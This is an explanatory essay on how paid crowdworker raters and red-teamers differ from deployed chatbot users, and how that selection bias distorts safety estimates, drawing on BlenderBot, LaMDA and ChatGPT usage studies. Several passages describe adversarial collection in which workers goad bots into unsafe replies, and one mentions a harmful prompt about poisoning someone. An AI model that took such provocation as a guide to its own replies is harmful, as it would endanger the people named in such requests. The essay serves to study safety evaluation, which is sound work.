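# Testing chatbots with paid raters: how crowdworker samples differ from a deployed system's users, and what that does to safety conclusions

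## How people are used to test a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Before releasing one, its developers want to know how often it will insult somebody, give dangerous advice or go along with a harmful request. To find out, they often pay people to talk to the chatbot or judge its responses. Many of these people are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. The developers then draw conclusions about a different and much larger group, the deployment audience, which is everyone who uses or will use the released system. Most of that audience are organic users, who open the chatbot for their own purposes and are not paid to use it.

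Researchers know about this mismatch. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) observed that neither crowdworkers nor trained experts are necessarily a system's intended audience. They still studied crowdworkers, because other groups can repeat a crowdworker task, whereas an experiment on a live product is difficult to set up and may be difficult to reproduce. This trade-off has shaped safety testing from the research chatbots of 2018 to 2022 up to the mass-market assistants of 2026. How much the mismatch matters depends on what the paid raters do.

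### Conversation partners and raters

These tests are black-box evaluations. The tester sends messages to the system and draws conclusions only from the exchanges, without inspecting the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal states. The results therefore depend on which messages people send and how they judge the replies. The conversation partner chats with the system, and the rater judges its replies. One person often does both jobs, but an unrepresentative group causes a different problem in each. If no conversation partner ever brings up an eating disorder, the test doesn't show how the chatbot would have replied. When a rater fails to recognise a veiled ethnic insult in a reply, the reply is recorded but counted as safe.

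*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), a survey of evaluation methods in twenty papers, describes human evaluation as a way to capture the user's point of view. It also describes it as gathering external annotators, or raters, to answer questions about a system's dialogues, but doesn't specify whether those raters should resemble users.

In a static test, raters judge fixed material, either the transcript of a finished conversation or a new reply to an old one. In an interactive test, a person chats with the system and then rates it. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an interactive test from the Dialog System Technology Challenge, a recurring research competition. The organisers randomly assigned undergraduates a chatbot and a topic, such as finding an apartment or asking for help with late homework. The students chatted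 for roughly 15 turns and then filled out a survey on qualities such as the chatbot's empathy, trustworthiness and relevance. Six students produced the 120 conversations in the final test set.

Static tests are cheaper to repeat, and they give every model the same text. But the person who wrote the human side of the transcript was talking to another system and cannot react to the reply being tested. Smith and colleagues add that evaluators may find it harder to judge a conversation they took no part in.

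Raters judge chatbots either one at a time or in pairs. In a single rating, the rater scores one reply or one conversation on a scale, typically from 1 to 5. People use such scales differently, and the first system a rater sees affects how they score later ones. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) replaced the scale with a forced choice between two whole conversations. The tester collects separate logs of people talking with model A and with model B, then shows a rater one log from each model side by side, with the models' lines in colour and the human lines in grey. The rater picks A or B in answer to one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" After many such trials, the tester uses a binomial test to check whether A's share of wins differs from one half by more than chance would explain.

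In ACUTE-Eval, one set of people converses with the chatbots and another set rates the conversations. In its cheaper "self-chat" form, each model plays both sides of the conversation and people only rate the result. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced Facebook's research chatbot BlenderBot, used ACUTE-Eval as its main evaluation. The paper used self-chat for some of its design choices and saved the full test, with human conversation partners, for the final stage.

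To choose their questions, Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings on about 20 raters each and kept the ones on which raters agreed most. For the question of which speaker is more interesting, agreement ranged from 69.6% with the worst wording to 86.7% with the best. They also dropped workers who did not prefer a conversation between two humans to one with a weak bot. This approach treats disagreement as noise, which makes sense when raters are judging whether a bot repeats itself but is riskier when raters of different backgrounds disagree about whether a remark is an insult.

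The choice of method can change the results considerably, apart from any effect of who the raters are. Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot with a version that had skipped its training on dialogue. When crowdworkers chose between the two models' replies during a chat, BlenderBot won 93% of conversations on the question of which sounded more human. When raters compared finished conversations between people and each model, it won 54% on the same question. Part of the gap comes from how wins were counted, since the 93% is a share of whole conversations and leaves out the opening turn. Counted by reply over all turns, the figure was 81%. The rest may arise because, as Smith and colleagues suspect, a nonsensical reply is obvious to the person who receives it but easier to miss for someone reading the conversation.

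### A safety test from start to finish

Tests of conversational quality tend to screen out rudeness. Smith and colleagues discarded every rating from any worker who had typed offensive language. A safety test has to include such messages because real users send them. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies suggesting that one human–bot conversation in ten may contain unprovoked abuse of the bot. The paper's own protocol, also from Facebook's AI laboratory, became a source of training data for later safety work.

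It begins with adversarial collection, a task in which participants try to provoke the system into unsafe replies. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to converse naturally with a bot for 14 turns while goading it into saying something unsafe. After each of the bot's replies the worker ticked a box to label it safe or unsafe, and three other workers later verified the labels. The result was 5,784 dialogues containing 78,874 utterances. Workers marked about 40% of the utterances as offensive, and roughly a third of those came from the bots. (How often the bots slipped depended partly on the wording of the instructions and on which workers came back for more.)

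The researchers used most of this material to train a classifier, a program that labels a message as safe or unsafe given the conversation so far. They held out 180 dialogues, 30 from each of six bots, for the human safety test. They cut each dialogue short, had every model under test write the next reply, and gave each reply to three independent raters. A rater could mark it "OK" or choose one of three grades of "not OK", based on a best guess at how much of the population would consider it unsafe: under 10%, under half, or more than half.

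The main model tested was BST 2.7B, the BlenderBot model with 2.7 billion parameters and no safety mechanism. In the protected versions, a classifier checked messages from both the user and the bot. When it flagged one, the bot proposed a new topic instead of sending its reply.

| System (figures in % of replies) | OK | Unsafe to under 10% of people | Unsafe to under half | Unsafe to over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
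| BST 2.7B alone | 55.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| with a classifier trained on earlier data | 87.2 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| with a classifier trained on the adversarial dialogues as well | 94.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| with that classifier and one for sensitive topics | 96.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The rise from 55.0% to 94.4% is large. The unsafe rate, the share of replies judged unsafe under a stated protocol, depends on the threshold. For BST 2.7B alone, it is 45% if every grade of "not OK" counts, about 27% without the mildest grade, and 12% if only replies that would trouble a majority count.

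The sample is also small. The percentages correspond to 99 and 170 replies out of 180, which suggests that Xu and colleagues merged the three verdicts on each reply into one. If so, the usual 95% interval around 94.4% runs from about 90% to 97%, and the further gain to 96.6% could well be due to chance. The interval accounts only for chance in which contexts entered the set, not for who the raters were.

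A comparison in the same paper shows why holding the contexts fixed was a sound decision. During live collection, workers labelled 29.4% of BST 2.7B's replies offensive, against 40.1% for a variant of the same model that used fewer gendered words. On the 180 fixed contexts, the two scored almost the same, at 55.0% and 55.6% OK. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking bots by the live figures, because workers differed in skill and gained experience as the collection went on. Part of any difference between two bots' live figures may therefore come from differences between the people who talked to them.

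Raters using this scale estimate how other people would react to a reply, rather than reporting their own reaction. The scale refers only to "the population", which could mean the rater's neighbours, all Americans or everyone who might ever open the chatbot. The score is therefore based on guesses, all of them made by English speakers in the United States. The design usefully discourages raters from enforcing their private dislikes. But if a reply seemed unsafe to every member of a group that makes up 8% of the population, and to nobody else, a rater who knew this would have to put the reply in the mildest grade.

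Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a setup based on consensus may miss language that offends minorities, and they call their viewpoint narrow and Western-centric. The consensus was also not especially strong. In a separate task, at least three workers labelled the type of offence in each utterance, and their agreement was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.53 for the simple choice between offensive and safe, which the researchers note is in line with other crowdsourced studies of offensive language.

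### Human ratings in 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues' raters made the final judgement on each system. In more recent work, raters' judgements often shape or check the scores that a program produces. The reward model is the clearest example. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and the developer fits a scoring program so that the gap between its two scores predicts their choice. A common formula is P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

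Raters differ in what they believe they are judging. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses two influential projects from 2022. Researchers at Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and picked workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, without filtering for agreement. Researchers at DeepMind asked whether a reply broke particular rules, such as a ban on financial advice. The paper interprets both projects as treating annotators' judgements as evidence about some further fact. If that is right, it matters whether annotators are well placed to judge that fact, and a crowdworker is surely better placed to spot financial advice than to say what would harm a stranger in another country.

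People also still red-team chatbots by hand, deliberately trying to make them misbehave, much as in Xu and colleagues' adversarial task. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) compares the model with its predecessor on difficult requests taken from real use of its products and from adversarial human red-teaming. The model's system card, the developer's description of its safety testing, mentions internal and external testers who tried to get around the safeguards. OpenAI ran automated attackers alongside them. Specialists may also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring replies, and so contribute their judgement before any reply exists.

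Some papers describe their raters in a table, and others don't describe them at all. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used ten raters per item from a pool of 550 and breaks that pool down by demographic group. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) used 61 evaluators, paid an average of $9.25 an hour, and lists their ages, nationalities and education. The list shows how narrow the sample was, with 56 of the 61 from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and South Africa, and all 61 holding a university degree. It doesn't include whether they had used chatbots before, or for what.

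*Kardia-R1* (2025) describes a chatbot for emotional support. Professional annotators scored its replies on five dimensions, including safety, and a language model made the final decision when they could not settle a disagreement by discussion. The paper reports that the annotators were paid fairly, but gives no figure. It also reports that the researchers neither recorded nor disclosed any personal information about them. Protecting the annotators' privacy is a respectable motive, but it means that nobody, including the researchers, can work out from the data how the annotators compare with people who would turn to such a chatbot in distress.

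Large developers' documents cover crowd workers only briefly. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a section headed "Crowd workers", but it shares one page with sections on extended thinking, the carbon footprint and the usage policy. The section also shares a page with others in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. This leaves very little room for the figures on country, age and language needed to compare the workers with Claude's users.

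### From a rater pool to an automated grader

The make-up of a rater pool would matter less if its influence ended with the test. It does not, because developers use the labels to build graders, programs that then judge far more replies than people could read. Suppose that the pool consists of several groups, that group g makes up a share w_g of it, and that a member of g marks reply x unsafe with probability p_g(x). A classifier that learns from individual labels in the standard way will, given enough data, estimate the chance of an "unsafe" label as

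P(unsafe | x) = Σ w_g · p_g(x),

which is the average opinion of that pool. More labels from the same pool bring the classifier closer to this average, whatever the deployment audience thinks.

Majority voting pulls the classifier further from the minority's judgments. Suppose nine in ten raters come from a group that marks a particular reply unsafe 10% of the time, and the tenth comes from a group that marks it unsafe 90% of the time. A single randomly drawn rater will mark the reply unsafe with probability 0.18, but a majority of three will do so with probability of only about 0.09. The classifier learns from the majority verdict, and its training data doesn't record who disagreed.

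Xu and colleagues trained their adversarial classifier on conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke unsafe replies from chatbots, and workers recruited for the same project later graded the chatbot it protected. On held-out adversarial dialogues, the classifier scored 80.8 on F1, a measure that combines the share of unsafe messages a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best classifier without that training data scored 61.5. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to training, since only their new classifier had trained on data closely resembling the test. They still expected it to be the most likely to succeed in real use, because they considered conversations between people and bots the closest match to deployment.

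For their 2025 competition, Mendonça and colleagues used a language model to translate the 2020 dialogues, along with other English data, into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Portuguese and Chinese, and offered the translations to teams for building safety detectors. The translated dialogues kept their original labels, so a team could train a Japanese detector on American crowdworkers' judgments of the English originals.

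The best team scored an ROC-AUC of 0.9648 on translated test conversations. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random unsafe reply a higher risk score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On a test set about cultural norms and laws in 50 countries, the best score was 0.5126. The old labels may not explain this low score, because it came from the organisers' baseline, an existing safety model from Meta's Llama family. The competing teams scored even lower. The cultural test's labels were also a weakness, because GPT-4o produced them and only one graduate student checked them.

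Such checks are now one of the main jobs left to human raters, and their design determines which errors raters can find. For another of the competition's test sets, GPT-4o labelled replies safe or unsafe, and a human annotator then reviewed those labelled unsafe. The annotator could catch false alarms this way, but not harmful replies that GPT-4o had labelled safe.

In the competition's other task, programs had to predict the students' survey answers. The best entry's correlation with the human scores averaged only 0.17 across ten qualities. All the automatic metrics favoured the chatbot from the French company Mistral, which the students had ranked significantly lower. Mendonça and colleagues call this strange but do not explain it. Because only six students gave ratings, it is hard to tell whether the programs' scores for Mistral were wrong or the students had unusual tastes.

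## The argument that the sample biases the safety conclusion

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, presented a family of dialogue models from Google and conceded that their crowdworkers might not fully reflect the user base. This alone doesn't make their safety results wrong, because an unusual sample can still give the right answer. The argument that it gives a wrong one has three premises:

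1. The sample and the deployment audience differ in composition, so that some groups make up a larger share of one than of the other.
2. Those groups also differ in how safe the chatbot is for them, either because they judge the same reply differently or because their messages draw different replies.
3. The resulting errors do not cancel out, and nobody corrects them.

If all three are true, the unsafe rate in the test differs from the unsafe rate among users. Statisticians call this selection bias, which arises when the people in the sample differ systematically from the people the result describes. Testing more people of the same kind does not remove it.

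### Objections to the premises

A critic can grant that testers differ from users and still ask why it matters, since any two large groups of people differ in something. Before release, there may be no users to compare the testers with. Thoppilan and colleagues described LaMDA as a recipe for later systems rather than a finished product, and those systems might have gone to schoolchildren or to engineers. On this view, nobody can call a sample unrepresentative until somebody names the audience. But without a known audience, the developer also can't say for whom the chatbot is safe.

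A stronger objection to the claim that groups judge replies differently is that raters often apply written rules instead of their own taste. LaMDA's raters worked from a list of safety objectives that ruled out, for example, investment advice and instructions for violent assault. If a rule is clear enough, the rater's background should make little difference, and disagreement just means that the rule is vague or the rater careless. However, the list also ruled out "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement", and a rater can only apply that rule by predicting how other people will react. Thoppilan and colleagues did not examine patterns of disagreement between their raters, so their results don't settle how much of the list raters from different backgrounds would apply in the same way.

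A developer can also reply that the errors do cancel, or even that they make the test stricter than real life. In adversarial collection, participants try to make the chatbot fail, which most users do not. Xu and colleagues found that, on their first task, workers who later returned for more provoked unsafe replies at a higher rate than those who stopped after one. A test that overrepresents such people probably overstates the unsafe rate in ordinary use, and the developer can treat the excess as a safety margin. But that margin covers only the failures these people think to look for, and Thoppilan and colleagues report that most of their participants found common problems but not rare ones.

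### The size of the bias

Suppose that people fall into groups. Let q_g be group g's share of the deployment audience, p_g its share of the sample, and r_g the unsafe rate for its members. (Here p_g is a share of people, not the labelling probability p_g(x) used earlier for classifiers.) The test measures Σ p_g · r_g, whereas the audience's rate is Σ q_g · r_g. Subtracting one from the other gives

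bias = Σ (p_g − q_g) · r_g.

In the following invented example, group B makes up 20% of users but only 5% of the sample, and everyone else belongs to group A.

| | Unsafe for A | Unsafe for B | Rate in the sample | Rate in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2% | 14% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Model Y | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The sample makes X look clearly safer than Y, but Y is slightly safer for the audience. A developer who released X based on this test would have chosen the less safe model and understated its unsafe rate by 1.8 percentage points.

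With only two groups, the formula simplifies to (p_B − q_B) · (r_B − r_A). For X this is −0.15 × 12 points, or −1.8 points. The bias is zero if the sample has the right share of B, or if the model is equally safe for both groups, as Y is. X has a lower unsafe rate than Y only if B makes up less than one sixth of the people counted, and B's shares of the sample and the audience are on opposite sides of that threshold.

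With more groups, the errors can cancel. Suppose the audience divides 50/30/20 between three groups with unsafe rates of 2%, 6% and 10%, and the sample divides 55/20/25. The overall unsafe rate is 4.8% in both, because the sample has too many people from both the group with the lowest rate and the group with the highest. But the cancellation depends on the model. If another model has rates of 2%, 10% and 6% for the same groups, the overall rate is 5.2% in the audience and 4.6% in the sample.

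Two details of real tests complicate the formula. First, the shares depend on what the developer counts. If each member of B sends twice as many messages as each member of A, then B receives a third of all replies despite being a fifth of the users, and X's unsafe rate per reply rises to 6.0%. Second, majority voting further dilutes a minority's judgments. Thoppilan and colleagues counted a reply as safe if at least two of three raters found no violation of each objective, and a group that supplies 5% of the raters will supply at least two of the three for only about 0.7% of replies.

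The formula also assumes that B's members in the sample are like B's members in the audience. They may not be, since someone doing a paid task may behave differently from someone of the same age and country who is asking for help. If t_g is the unsafe rate that the test finds for group g, and r_g is still the rate in real use, the full error is

Σ (p_g − q_g) · r_g + Σ p_g · (t_g − r_g).

The part containing (p_g − q_g) comes from the mix of groups, and the part containing (t_g − r_g) comes from differences between testers and users within a group. Reweighting the results to match the audience corrects only for the mix. Suppose the test finds an unsafe rate of 8% for B on model X, when the true rate is 14%. Perfect reweighting would then give X a rate of 3.2%, below Y's 4.0%, so the developer would still choose the wrong model.

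### Why more ratings do not help

The margins published with test results usually cover only sampling error, which comes from chance in which cases entered the sample. For Xu and colleagues' 94.4%, the simplest formula gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.944 × 0.056 / 180) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 points either way. Four times as many dialogues would halve it. It would be the same whether the raters were Texan students or a perfect cross-section of the world's chatbot users.

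Selection bias makes this margin misleading, and more so as the sample grows. In the example above, a test of model X on 100 replies would typically give 2.6% with a margin of about 3.1 points, wide enough to include the true rate of 4.4%. A test on 10,000 replies would have a margin of 0.3 points, far too narrow to include it. A comment quoted in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, attributes the problem to the error bars, which it says should cover the total error and not only the sampling error.

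Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how the total error depends on the selection of people. For a sample of n people from a population of N,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. The square root shrinks as the sample approaches the whole population. The term ρ, called the "data defect correlation", is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample. If people for whom the chatbot is unsafe are less likely to become testers, ρ is negative and the test understates the unsafe rate.

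In the derivation, each person has a value G, which is 1 if the reply they receive is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and a marker R, which is 1 if they are in the sample and 0 if not. The sample average of G is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is the sampled fraction f = n/N. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation of R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which equals √((N − n)/n).

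This is only algebra, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded values are correct. Meng treats false or distorted answers as a separate and much harder problem. That problem matters for Xu and colleagues' test, whose raters recorded guesses about other people's reactions.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to appear in the survey data as his supporters, with a ρ of about −0.005. Meng calculated that even with a ρ this close to zero, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. He calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

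The same calculation applies to the invented chatbot. Suppose X has 100 million users and the developer recruits 1,000 testers, 5% of them from group B. An error of −1.8 points then corresponds to a ρ of about −0.0003. The test is about as accurate as a random sample of 130 users, whose typical chance error is also 1.8 points. Recruiting a million testers in the same proportions would not improve on this. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies Meng's result to machine learning and likewise concludes that the effective size of a dataset depends crucially on its quality.

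Even a biased sample has little room for error if it covers nearly the whole population. Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, therefore stress a sample's size relative to the population rather than its absolute size. A thousand testers are 0.001% of 100 million users, which is too small a share to limit the error in a chatbot test.

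Meng also derives a "Law of Large Populations". In random sampling, ρ is typically around 1/√N, which cancels the effect of the population's size. Without random sampling, ρ may not shrink this way, and if it stays constant, the error grows with √N relative to the ordinary standard error. However, a chatbot test does not automatically get worse when the chatbot gains users. As long as B makes up 5% of the testers and 20% of the users, the bias for model X is 1.8 points whether there are a million users or 100 million, and ρ gets smaller as the number of users grows.

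Nobody can estimate ρ from the test data alone, because a sample contains only people with R = 1, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out. Meng could compare surveys with the election result, and Bradley and colleagues had official vaccination figures, but no official count exists of the replies that a chatbot's users would consider unsafe.

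### Who writes, who judges and who gets hurt

The people who write the messages, the people who judge the replies and the people an unsafe reply could harm can be three different populations, though "the sample" has so far meant a single group.

Google employees and crowdworkers wrote the conversations with LaMDA, while a vendor supplied the 116 people who judged safety. All were in the United States, and Thoppilan and colleagues tried to recruit a representative set of voices for both tasks. Even so, 56% of the writers who answered a demographic survey were aged 25 to 34, compared with 34% of the judges. Only 6% of the writers had stopped at high school or some college, compared with 23% of the judges, and no writer was 65 or older. If older users tend to ask about different things, the older judges could not make up for the missing messages, because they saw only replies to what younger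 people had written.

In ordinary use, the same person writes the message and reads the reply. A test that gives the two jobs to different people can lead to the wrong safety conclusion even if both groups are representative. Suppose that model X's higher unsafe rate appears only when both the writer and the reader belong to B, and that the rate is 2% for every other combination. Members of B might write in a dialect, for instance, and the chatbot might answer with an insult that only speakers of the dialect recognise.

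Among real users, the overall rate is still 4.4%, because members of B read the replies to their own messages. But if the developer assigns judges to conversations at random, and B makes up exactly 20% of both writers and judges, the writer and judge both come from B in only 4% of conversations, so the test gives a rate of about 2.5%. To remove this error, the developer would have to match judges to writers, for example by having B's members judge the replies to B's messages.

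The people in danger may not be users. One of the adversarial messages in the LaMDA paper asks how to poison a girlfriend. She neither writes the message nor judges the reply, and she may never have used a chatbot. Raters need to recognise dangerous information in this case, whether or not they resemble her, and a toxicologist from an unrepresentative background would do that better than a representative panel of users. The case for a representative sample is strongest when the harm depends on how the reader takes the reply, as with an insult, or on what users write.

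### When comparisons survive

Developers often want to know which of two models is safer, and selection bias does less damage to the answer. If the same people test models X and Y, the error in the measured difference is

Σ (p_g − q_g) · (r_g,X − r_g,Y).

The shares add up to one in both the sample and the audience, so this error is zero whenever the gap between the two models is the same for every group. Even if the gap varies, a model with the lower unsafe rate in every group ranks as safer whatever the shares are. The ranking can therefore reverse, as it does in the table, only if X is safer for some groups and Y for others.

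Suppose a developer adds a filter to X that halves its unsafe rate for both groups. The rate would fall from 2.6% to 1.3% in the sample and from 4.4% to 2.2% in the audience. The developer would estimate the halving correctly from the sample but underestimate the audience's unsafe rate both before and after the filter. If release required an unsafe rate below 2%, the filtered model would pass based on the sample, even though its rate in the audience was above the limit.

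Statisticians disagreed over a similar question during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended a survey of Facebook users that they had helped to design and run. The survey collected about 250,000 American responses a week, and they admitted that it overestimated how many people had been vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues had calculated that its national estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 20 people. They also argued that the bias made comparisons unreliable, since the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate on March 27, 2021 had a correlation of only 0.26 with the official ranking.

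Reinhart and Tibshirani replied that the states were hard to rank in March, when most adults were not yet eligible and vaccination rates were similar everywhere. By early May, after eligibility had widened and the states' rates had diverged, the correlation had reached 0.8. In their simulations, matching even the poor March ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. They had an interest in defending their own survey, but their reply shows that a sample that is bad for measuring a level can be much better for measuring differences.

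Their defence depends on the bias being roughly the same for everything compared. A chatbot test has an advantage over the survey because the same raters can judge both models, whereas each state in the survey had its own respondents. But a new model may fail in a new way that affects one group more than others. Comparing a model with a slightly updated version is therefore more reliable than comparing models from two different companies, which may have quite different weaknesses.

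Whether a biased sample could reverse a comparison also depends on the size of the difference. In Xu and colleagues' test, the unsafe rate fell from 45.0% for BlenderBot alone to 5.6% with the classifier trained on adversarial dialogues. The make-up of their rater pool is unknown, so this example again assumes that some group made up 5% of raters and 20% of users. It also treats the scores as averages of individual verdicts. Even if everyone in that group considered every reply unsafe with the classifier and no reply unsafe without it, the unsafe rate across all users would still be about 17 points lower with the classifier.

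The unsafe rate itself is far less certain. Depending on that group's verdicts, a measured rate of 5.6% could correspond to a rate between 4.7% and 20.5% among users facing the same adversarial dialogues. A developer could conclude that the classifier reduced the overall unsafe rate, but not that fewer than one reply in ten would be unsafe.

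## Who rates chatbots and who uses them

The argument's first premise is that chatbot raters and users differ demographically. The figures needed to check this are incomplete for both groups. Most of the figures on raters come from small surveys that a few developers ran between 2020 and 2022. The best figures on users come from OpenAI and cover only ChatGPT. Any comparison is therefore between the raters of several older systems and the users of one newer product.

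### The raters

Google published unusually detailed demographics for the 116 people who judged LaMDA's safety. They were 53% men and 46% women. About 41% were White, 27% Black, 15% Hispanic and 11% Asian, and raters could choose more than one ethnicity. Google's researchers were mainly concerned about age, and said people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among their crowdworkers. In the safety pool, 11% were 18 to 24 and 4% were 65 or older.

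*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a voluntary survey of 21 of OpenAI's labellers (raters), who were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Only 19 of them answered the survey in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. That is four, four and three people, so a single different answer would have changed a figure by more than five points.

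*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of the documents behind six families of language models, misreports this survey when it describes the labellers as based mainly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%). The survey asked about ethnicity and nationality, not residence. The 53% is the share who chose "Southeast Asian" as an ethnicity. The form had no South Asian option, so some of the Bangladeshi labellers may have picked the nearest label.

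According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers all lived in the United States, 68% were White, and there were almost as many women as men. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

After 2022 the large developers disclosed much less about their raters. Chalkidis found no further information on the labellers for GPT-4 or its successors up to GPT-5. In its documents for later Claude models, Anthropic mentions "several data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these included collecting raters' preferences.

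The workers may know equally little about the developers. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, from January 2026, a freelance writer describes rating chatbots for several outside contractors without ever learning whose product it was. Some tasks involved trying to make a model break its own rules on offensive content. The writer supposes many other freelance writers do such work when they have little other work. If so, these pools contain an unusual number of professional writers, which a survey of age and ethnicity would not show.

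Academic papers disclose more about their annotators, though their descriptions can be hard to compare. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) assesses how language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotators. Its coding guide counts annotators as native speakers if their reported ethnicity matches the language of the task. That rule would misclassify a Korean American who grew up speaking only English.

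### The users

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Programs classified the messages, so nobody on the research team read them. By July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's adults. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported more than a billion users.

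These users are young. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among users who had given their age, those from 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages. The share has probably fallen since. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 accounted for a growing share, although those under 35 still sent the most messages. In OpenAI's monthly figures, as transcribed by the marketing firm Thrive Agency, people aged 18 to 24 sent 36.1% of messages in April 2025 and 30.3% in March 2026. The 2025 figure is well below 46%. The narrower age band and the different months may explain only part of the gap, so the exact share of young adults is uncertain.

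Men no longer make up most of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI does not ask for users' gender but infers it from first names, leaving out names that are ambiguous or missing from its lists. On this measure, about 80% of active users were men in the first months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the share with typically feminine names at 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025, and describes adoption as "resembling the general adult population". That may be fair for gender, but it cannot be true of age if people under 26 send nearly half of the messages.

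Countries also differ from the worldwide average. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that messages from people with feminine names clearly outnumber the rest in Brazil and Poland, while masculine names are most dominant in countries including Pakistan and Bangladesh. It also reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Since July 2023, the number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia.

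Chatterji and colleagues classified nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations as practical guidance, seeking information or writing. About one message in ten was a request for tutoring or teaching. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, but ChatGPT was then receiving about 2.6 billion messages a day, so that share came to roughly 50 million.

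What people use chatbots for also varies by group. Chatterji and colleagues matched some accounts to public education records and found that 37% of messages from people without a bachelor's degree were work-related, compared with 46% from people with one. About half of that gap disappeared after they adjusted for occupation and other traits. A second paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In Brazil, the share of conversations about education was 9 to 22 percentage points higher among people aged 18 to 25 than among those over 35. In Nigeria, the share about health was 2 to 11 points higher among women than among men, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker. If raters write about what matters to them, a panel with few young Brazilians or Nigerian women will produce too few conversations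 about education and health.

ChatGPT's users do not represent the users of every chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues classed 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as computer programming and cite an earlier study in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The two percentages have different denominators, because the Claude study included only conversations that might involve a job. Even so, Chatterji and colleagues think the gap partly reflects different kinds of users. A panel of raters that matched ChatGPT's users could therefore be a poor match for Claude's.

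The figures on users are also incomplete. The main sample leaves out anyone who gave an age under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and deleted conversations. People may be more likely to delete conversations they don't want others to see, some of which would matter to a safety test. OpenAI's regularly updated *Signals individual data* also excludes business accounts and the company's coding product, Codex, so it probably understates professional and technical use.

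### The two populations side by side

In the table below, a dash marks a trait for which these sources give no comparable figure.

| Trait | InstructGPT labellers, 2022 | LaMDA safety raters, 2022 | Anthropic crowdworkers, 2022 | ChatGPT users, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People described | 19 | 116 | — | over 1 billion |
| Country | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | all in the US | all in the US | worldwide |
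| Language of the conversations | at least 96% English | English | — | over half of users mainly use another language |
| Aged 18–24 | 26% | 11% | — | 30% of messages |
| Aged 25–34 | 47% | 34% | — | 36% of messages |
| Aged 45 or older | 16% | 34% | about 20% | 15% of messages |
| Women | 44% | 46% | about half | over half, judging by first names |
| College degree | 89% | 77% | over 70% | — |
| White | 32% | 41% | 68% | — |
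| Used chatbots before | — | — | — | all |
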